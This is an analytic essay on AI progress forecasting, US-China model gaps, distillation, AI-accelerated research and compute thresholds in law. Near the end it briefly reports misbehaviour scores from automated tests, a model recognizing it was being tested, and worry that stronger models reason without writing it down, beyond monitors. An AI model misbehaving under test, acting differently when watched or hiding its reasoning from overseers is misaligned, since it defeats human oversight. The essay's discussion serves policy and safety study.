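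Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after DeepSeek released R1 that US export controls had failed, and he wants to sell more chips in China. Anthropic wants tighter controls and less distillation, and would face weaker competition if it got both.

Another claim is that efficiency gains are worth more to whoever has more chips. Much of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that a method available to everyone leaves the ratio between developers unchanged. Patel and colleagues expected American companies to almost immediately copy any improvement that DeepSeek published. An Epoch AI author weakly guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and gives this as the reason the ability gap has stayed about the same, though data on total compute are poor.

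Large developers gain proportionally more from new methods only if those methods work better at scale, as the Transformer did. Nobody has shown that recent inventions do. Some of DeepSeek's ideas, such as using separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, need large scale, but others help small companies too. American companies could still pull ahead by adding chips faster. An Epoch AI analysis predicts that the gap will not narrow much before about 2028, because of export controls and the difficulty of rapidly expanding chip production in China. Its forecast for later years is less certain. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. In June, after Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

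### Would a slower American frontier slow its followers?

If Chinese developers depend on American models, a slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this idea only in a limited form. He writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their current lead, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. ChinaTalk's article argues that the United States can slow down by more than that, and considers two policies.

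One policy would limit what American companies can use, such as their compute. IFP's exchange rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute gives a rough estimate of the effect. Giving up half their compute would cut American developers' lead from about 6.5 months to about 3.25, and giving up three-quarters would seem to erase it. That overstates the loss, because followers gain less from copying as they catch up. With no better model to copy, Chinese developers would still have only a quarter as much compute, and their lag would grow again. ChinaTalk's author concludes that such limits would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

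Under the other policy, companies would keep building models but wait longer to release them. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following, a six-month delay would leave them without about six months of new models to learn from. The gap measured by release dates would shrink, while the real gap might stay the same or widen. The policy depends on keeping unreleased models secure and their methods secret, which is difficult when staff change jobs and talk about their work.

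A complete halt would be a harder case, though Chinese developers would not slow down at once, because they could keep learning from models already on the market. Greenblatt's equation implies that a follower with equal staff and a sixteenth of the leader's research compute would need about two years to repeat, without help, seven months of the leader's progress in methods. Help would shorten that, perhaps to not much more than seven months. A shortage of chips would slow the follower most after it caught up, when it would have to find new methods itself.

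The dependence may not last either. Zhang banned distillation to try to build research that does not rely on American models, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it kept imitating. American restrictions on distillation push other Chinese companies in the same direction. Companies that stop distilling would fall further behind at first, as ByteDance has, but a later American slowdown would affect them less.

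## What efficiency gains mean for forecasts of AI ability

The advantage of a few months' lead and the loss from a slowdown both depend on how fast ability is rising at the frontier. Forecasters often estimate this rate from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. After three years, the leading developers would have about 3,400 times their starting effective compute but only 125 times their starting physical compute.

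### From effective compute to ability

A forecaster also needs a rule that links effective compute to some measure of ability. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that

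time horizon ∝ (efficiency × training compute)^0.454.

Under this rule, ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months. This fits METR's measurement of a doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The agreement is partly circular, because Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of efficiency growth, about 3.5-fold a year, comes from the same analysis.

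The last column below gives the time needed to go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, which are about 21 times as long.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every | From a day to a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 6.8 months | 2.5 years |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold | 8.0 months | 2.9 years |
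| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 5.4 months | 2.0 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 9.1 months | 3.3 years |
| None | 3-fold | 3-fold | 16.7 months | 6.1 years |

Efficiency growth is the harder rate to estimate. The better-supported estimates for leading developers range from twofold to sixfold a year, and that range alone shifts the forecast date when AI can do month-long tasks by almost a year. The last row is also based on the assumption that methods would keep improving threefold a year even if developers stopped adding chips, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume they would not.

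### If compute growth slows

Developers need compute to test new methods as well as to train finished models. Whitfill and colleagues therefore make progress in efficiency depend on the compute used for experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is efficiency and *E* is experiment compute. *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new improvements become to find as methods get better. When *E* grows at a steady exponential rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so efficiency grows almost as fast as experiment compute.

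A slowdown in chip purchases then slows growth in both compute and efficiency. Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency growth falls from about 4.6-fold a year to 2.1-fold, and the time horizon grows half as fast as before. A forecaster who assumed threefold efficiency growth throughout would expect the time horizon's growth to slow by only about 30%.

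Whitfill and colleagues support the model with two kinds of evidence. They reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and found that compute and the time horizon of its models grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. They also compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, where the training methods stayed the same. The time horizon rose with training compute in both families, following a similar trend over about four orders of magnitude.

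Neither test is decisive, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge about the second. The second test covers only two model families, and the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, though less so after correcting for how much text each model was trained on. The first test has a more basic weakness, because when two quantities both grow steadily for seven years, the data cannot show whether one caused the other.

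Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a model would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, this would happen in 2033. Completing such tasks 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years, because developers would reach that harder target later, so slower growth would affect more of the years before it.

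The model omits research staff. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Compute largely determines progress in both versions, but data from the first year after their paper appeared do not fit that pattern well.

### Faster progress than compute predicts

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised growth estimates, reports that the time horizon of models released in 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew about tenfold a year. Under the 0.454 rule, effective compute would have had to grow about 160-fold a year. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have had to improve about 32-fold a year, far more than any good estimate for leading developers.

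The rule probably changed when developers started training models to reason. Epoch AI finds that progress on three of its four measures sped up in this period, when developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Part of the faster progress therefore reflects what developers chose to train for.

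*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown because the boost from reinforcement learning should fade once developers can no longer quickly raise its share of compute. Post-training may already take more than half of training-related compute at the leading companies, in which case its share cannot double again. By late 2026, however, progress seemed to be speeding up.

### The published loss curves

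In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

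A developer with a loss of 0.76 would need 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematics problems one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

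The steep line covers less than a year, and there are competing explanations for it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI was catching up. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its last successful large run had needed, so it could scale up quickly several times in a row. In this account, ordinary human research and spare compute explain most of the drop in loss, which will slow once OpenAI has used them up.

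OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027". The catch-up account is the better guess for 2026, but it doesn't rule out his forecast for 2027.

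A forecaster who accepts the steep line still has to convert loss into ability. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and warned that models with equal losses can differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The public ECI's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. A forecaster using loss alone would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 is more capable.

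IT之家 reports the same thing at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure if it became the basis for a limit.

Pachocki replies to such objections that tests become outdated while loss stays informative. Most current tests would reveal little about GPT-2, and by about the time of GPT-4, models scored nearly the maximum on the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss is probably the better measure for comparing one developer's pretrained models over many years, but it is a poor measure for comparing developers, because they measure it on different test data.

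### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI has sped up research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview about 15 staff. METR released its findings on November 5, 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

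METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP also makes very large runs an unlikely explanation. METR attributed most of the current speedup to the company's heavy use of AI in research. Staff said AI helped mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. METR also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

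Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, telling ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

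Most of the criticism concerns the cause of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, which would explain its speedup without any help from coding agents. METR's finding that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits this explanation, but later adoption would not explain a pace that kept rising through 2026.

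Part of the acceleration may have been a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and shows that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from one larger model would not recur every year, so forecasters who treat the whole gain as a new trend may expect too much. dprkay still thinks the current pace is about double the old pace, but estimates that it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted also named hiring as one of the main causes of the acceleration.

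Tadepalli accepts the faster pace but attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, doubling progress through labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor. If research compute also doubles, labor only needs to double. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict his argument, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

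AI may improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecast.

Progress looks less discouraging at lower reliability. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For tasks half as long, its estimate for March was 23%. The length of tasks that the agents complete about one time in four therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's old trend. Agents that fail most of the time can still help researchers who check their work, but a company cannot hand over its research to them.

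### Whether research can speed up without more chips

If AI does more of the research, the main question for a forecaster is whether efficiency can keep rising when the supply of chips doesn't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the strongest version of this possibility. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends on

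*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If *r* is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain and progress slows. In Davidson's illustration, efficiency rises steeply within five to eight months of full automation when *r* is high enough.

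Davidson's *r* is the same ratio as *λ*/*β* in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, so their figure of 0.95 is just below the threshold. But that figure is for labor and experiment compute combined. In the version with research staff, labor has a weight of 0.67 and compute has a weight of 0.33. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, only labor grows, and the effective ratio falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. By this calculation, progress would not take off without more chips. But the calculation covers only more copies of the same AI researcher, and researchers with better judgment would waste fewer experiments.

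Even below the threshold, AI labor could keep progress going for some time. If AI agents multiplied research labor tenfold a year while compute stayed flat, the same equation implies that the time horizon would still nearly double every year. This assumes that labor can replace experiments without limit, which is the main point of disagreement. If every new method needs a minimum number of test runs, the supply of chips limits progress, however many researchers a company has.

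Some methods, like the Transformer, save more compute at larger scales, which also supports the case for a compute limit. Researchers may need large runs to discover such a method's value, and they need larger ones to benefit fully from it. Davidson agrees that these methods inflate estimates of *r*, but thinks the error is small because companies measure their progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements.

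In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model, so its efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. Part of this gain comes from the larger run, which suits the new methods. With the company's 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would produce a model that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match, a 2.5-fold gain. Correcting for this removes about a quarter of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. The correction would make little difference if *r* were 2, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9.

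Direct tests of AI models as researchers have given mixed results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. METR calculated that human contestants spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while two older models achieved nothing. The best of the six was more cost-effective than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300.

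Newer models may do better, and few easy gains remain in the contest after people have set 77 records. METR also warns that training the contest's 124-million-parameter model is probably very different from training a frontier model.

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Greenblatt's equation implies that losing 30% of compute slows progress by 15%, and losing 40% of labor slows it by 24%. The researchers therefore seem to value agents as much as a speedup of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times, well below the doubling at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, and people are bad at judging such trades, but the gap is another reason to doubt that AI caused all of the acceleration.

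Pachocki argues that progress could speed up because simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, as some solutions in mathematics did. A model can check a proof on a few chips, but it may need thousands to test whether a new training method works at scale. The comparison therefore supports his view most where small experiments reliably predict large-scale results, such as in finding cheaper ways to run a model.

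Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training runs didn't grow any faster, so forecasts that tie progress strictly to training compute are too pessimistic. But nobody has yet observed a developer speeding up while its research compute stayed flat, so forecasts of an explosion in AI ability on a fixed number of chips go well beyond the data.

### What a forecaster can track

The competing explanations make different predictions for 2027:

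| Explanation of the 2026 acceleration | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was catching up on pretraining | Its loss falls more slowly once it has used up the stored research and spare compute |
| Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late | Its scores keep rising at the new pace, but the pace does not increase again |
| Companies expanded their research compute | Progress slows when research compute grows more slowly, even if agents improve |
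| AI does more of the research and needs few extra chips | Progress keeps speeding up even when research compute grows slowly |

Research compute is therefore worth tracking separately from training compute, although few developers publish it. Davidson asks companies to report how well their newest methods perform with the previous year's compute. This would measure how much efficiency rises when chips are fixed, and would help settle the dispute about *r* more directly than any benchmark.

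Scores and time horizons track the growth of ability, which METR (2026) calls a lagging measure because outsiders see it only after developers have built the improvements into a model. Waiting for public release adds a further delay. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could defensibly see a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace.

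Until companies publish more, a forecaster can combine loss, which measures pretraining, with post-training scores from the same developer. Success rates on real tasks at 80% reliability help show whether higher scores have led to more useful work. If loss and scores both improve quickly while reliability on real tasks barely changes, a forecast based on effective compute will predict test results better than it predicts how much research AI can take over.

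## Who can obtain a given ability, and rules that rely on compute thresholds

Forecasts of AI ability mostly concern the strongest models, but most people gain access to an ability later, once it is cheap. They can train their own model, run one whose weights someone else has released, or pay to use one on another company's servers. Efficiency gains lower the cost of all three, but by very different amounts.

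### Training, downloading and buying

Training has the highest upfront cost. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $69 million, assuming H100 chips that cost $2 an hour and each do 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second. DeepSeek's weaker H800 chips reached less than half that speed when training DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's speed, the run would cost about $160 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much.

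Every year, better methods lower the cost of training a model with a given ability, but a developer also needs researchers, experiments and thousands of chips at once, so very few organizations can train a strong model.

Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training but needs enough memory to hold it. The largest models need several data center chips, so most users pay a hosting company. They can still save a lot. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

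Paying to use a model has no upfront cost, and it has widened access the most, if access means the number of people who can afford an ability. The price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed standard fell about 725-fold in under 18 months.

However, a seller or a government can withdraw access that people have bought. In June 2026, White House export controls shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were still offline a week later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so released weights give lasting access, though they reach fewer people directly.

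### How long the spread takes

Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on general tests, as measured by the ECI. In AISI's hacking tests, the lag depended on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises. The American government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

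The best open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary home computer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters, which take up about 370 GB at four bits each, while a top gaming card of 2025 had 32 GB of memory. People with one such card have to use much smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these small models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier on common tests.

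That estimate is old and probably makes small models look better than they are, because their developers often tune them for the tests. Distillation can make part of an ability available on home computers almost immediately. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on a science test, and it takes up about 16 GB at four bits per parameter. Small models probably lag further on long tasks, where the task's history also has to fit in the graphics card's memory.

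### Time to prepare defenses

The delay matters for safety because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only a few companies offer a dangerous ability, they can monitor its use, block requests and ban users. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. AISI says defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before others get the same ability without safeguards.

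In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have matched these two between August and November.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of both on one test. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model for hacking, at a level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before the April jump. Defenders thus seem to have had at least six months to prepare,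 and Z.ai's limited first release gave them a little more time. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its earlier measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

It is unclear how much harm the spread has caused so far. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos detected no increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such a poll would miss a small increase and attacks on institutions. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

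Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since open models help the organizations that have the staff to use them. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

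### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers cannot write a separate rule for every model, so several laws apply extra duties once training compute passes a fixed number of operations. The first such threshold came in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump later revoked it. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The two best-known thresholds now in force are in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, the law California passed the following year:

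| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Effect of passing it | Regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model counts as a frontier model, and its maker as a frontier developer |
| Duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days) |
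| Extra duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk |

A company can contest the EU presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Which models a compute threshold covers depends on which operations count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The EU also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If V4-Pro's took a similar amount, the model is over the threshold. V4.1-Flash, which is better than V4-Pro at software work, took less than half as much pretraining compute. It stays under the threshold unless its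 later training took more compute than its pretraining.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer in October 2026 can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed the order.

The formula for a follower's lag, ln *R* ÷ ln *a*, also gives the number of years before a model below the line can match one that was above it. Here *R* is the original model's compute divided by the line, and *a* is still the yearly fall in the compute needed. For example, an original model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has an *R* of 5 against a 10^26 line:

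| Yearly fall in compute needed | Original 2 × 10^26, line 10^26 | Original 5 × 10^26, line 10^26 | Original 5 × 10^26, line 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining methods alone) | 8 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold (including copying from leaders) | 3 months | 7 months | 17 months |

Lowering a compute threshold tenfold adds only 10 to 25 months before models below it can match those above it, depending on how fast efficiency improves. The delay can be much shorter. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is under both the original and lowered thresholds, matched Grok 4 after five months, though Grok 4's inefficient training makes this an extreme case.

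Governments could try to slow the decline in the compute needed for a given ability by limiting compute for research, but the limits would have to be very strict. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the operations in the experiments that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

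Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit on compute might affect future inventions more than it would have affected past ones.

### The argument over 10^26

In his December 2026 disclosure about Claude's training compute, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some capable models. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He also expects AI to do more of the research on training methods, so models may improve faster even if training runs barely grow. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

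McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because efficient training would leave it with more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, but outsiders cannot check the claim without training compute totals for each model. Anthropic may already fall under SB 53 because of a larger model, but its smaller models would still not count as frontier models under that law.

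The disclosure also creates a problem for international agreements. backslashN notes that some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods freely, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, 10^26 FLOP takes about 38,000 chips for 90 days, but 10^25 takes only about 3,800, a cluster that inspectors would find much harder to spot.

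Despite these weaknesses, compute is hard to replace as a basis for rules because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, so regulators can ask for safety measures before the model exists. Large runs also need many scarce chips and much electricity, which outsiders can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that ability used to rise predictably with the scale of pretraining, so governments could prepare for the next model, and that preparing becomes harder when ability comes from other sources.

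*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be dangerous. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. More efficient training would reduce those numbers, but the projection shows why a low threshold needs a way to exempt ordinary models.

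### Other ways to draw the line

A revenue test is easy to check and spares small companies the cost of compliance. Used alone, however, it would miss small developers with strong models and include large companies whose models pose little risk, because it measures the company rather than the model. SB 53 applies a revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes limits based on pretraining loss. According to the Free Press Journal, companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could monitor AI behavior well enough, for instance with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Loss reflects improvements in methods that a count of operations does not, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, thought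 loss a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Another is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the end of the training schedule, because customers do not pay for low loss. To look weaker on tests of ability, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

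A third problem is that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

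A common limit would also require the same test for every model. OpenAI's figure of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 come from different texts, so they are not comparable.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict all the compute a company spends on improving AI ability, including experiments. This avoids the weakness McCandlish described, because a company could not escape the limit by making each training run smaller. Regulators would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have reason to relabel theirs. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count too much rather than too little, while leaving room for safety research. Inspectors would need access to internal records, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access to outside evaluators.

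Tests of ability measure the risk most directly, but a developer can run them only once a model is at least partly trained, and the results depend on the testers' effort. Anthropic proposes combining these tests with loss as an early warning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a new model in their own research, to leave time for testing.

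The best arrangement is probably to require developers to notify regulators when training a model takes more than about 10^25 FLOP, and then to use ability tests to decide which models need stricter rules. Regulators would also need the power to test strong models below that threshold, which the European Commission has through its power to designate them. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because regulators can still order a company to restrict a closed model afterward but cannot recall downloaded copies.
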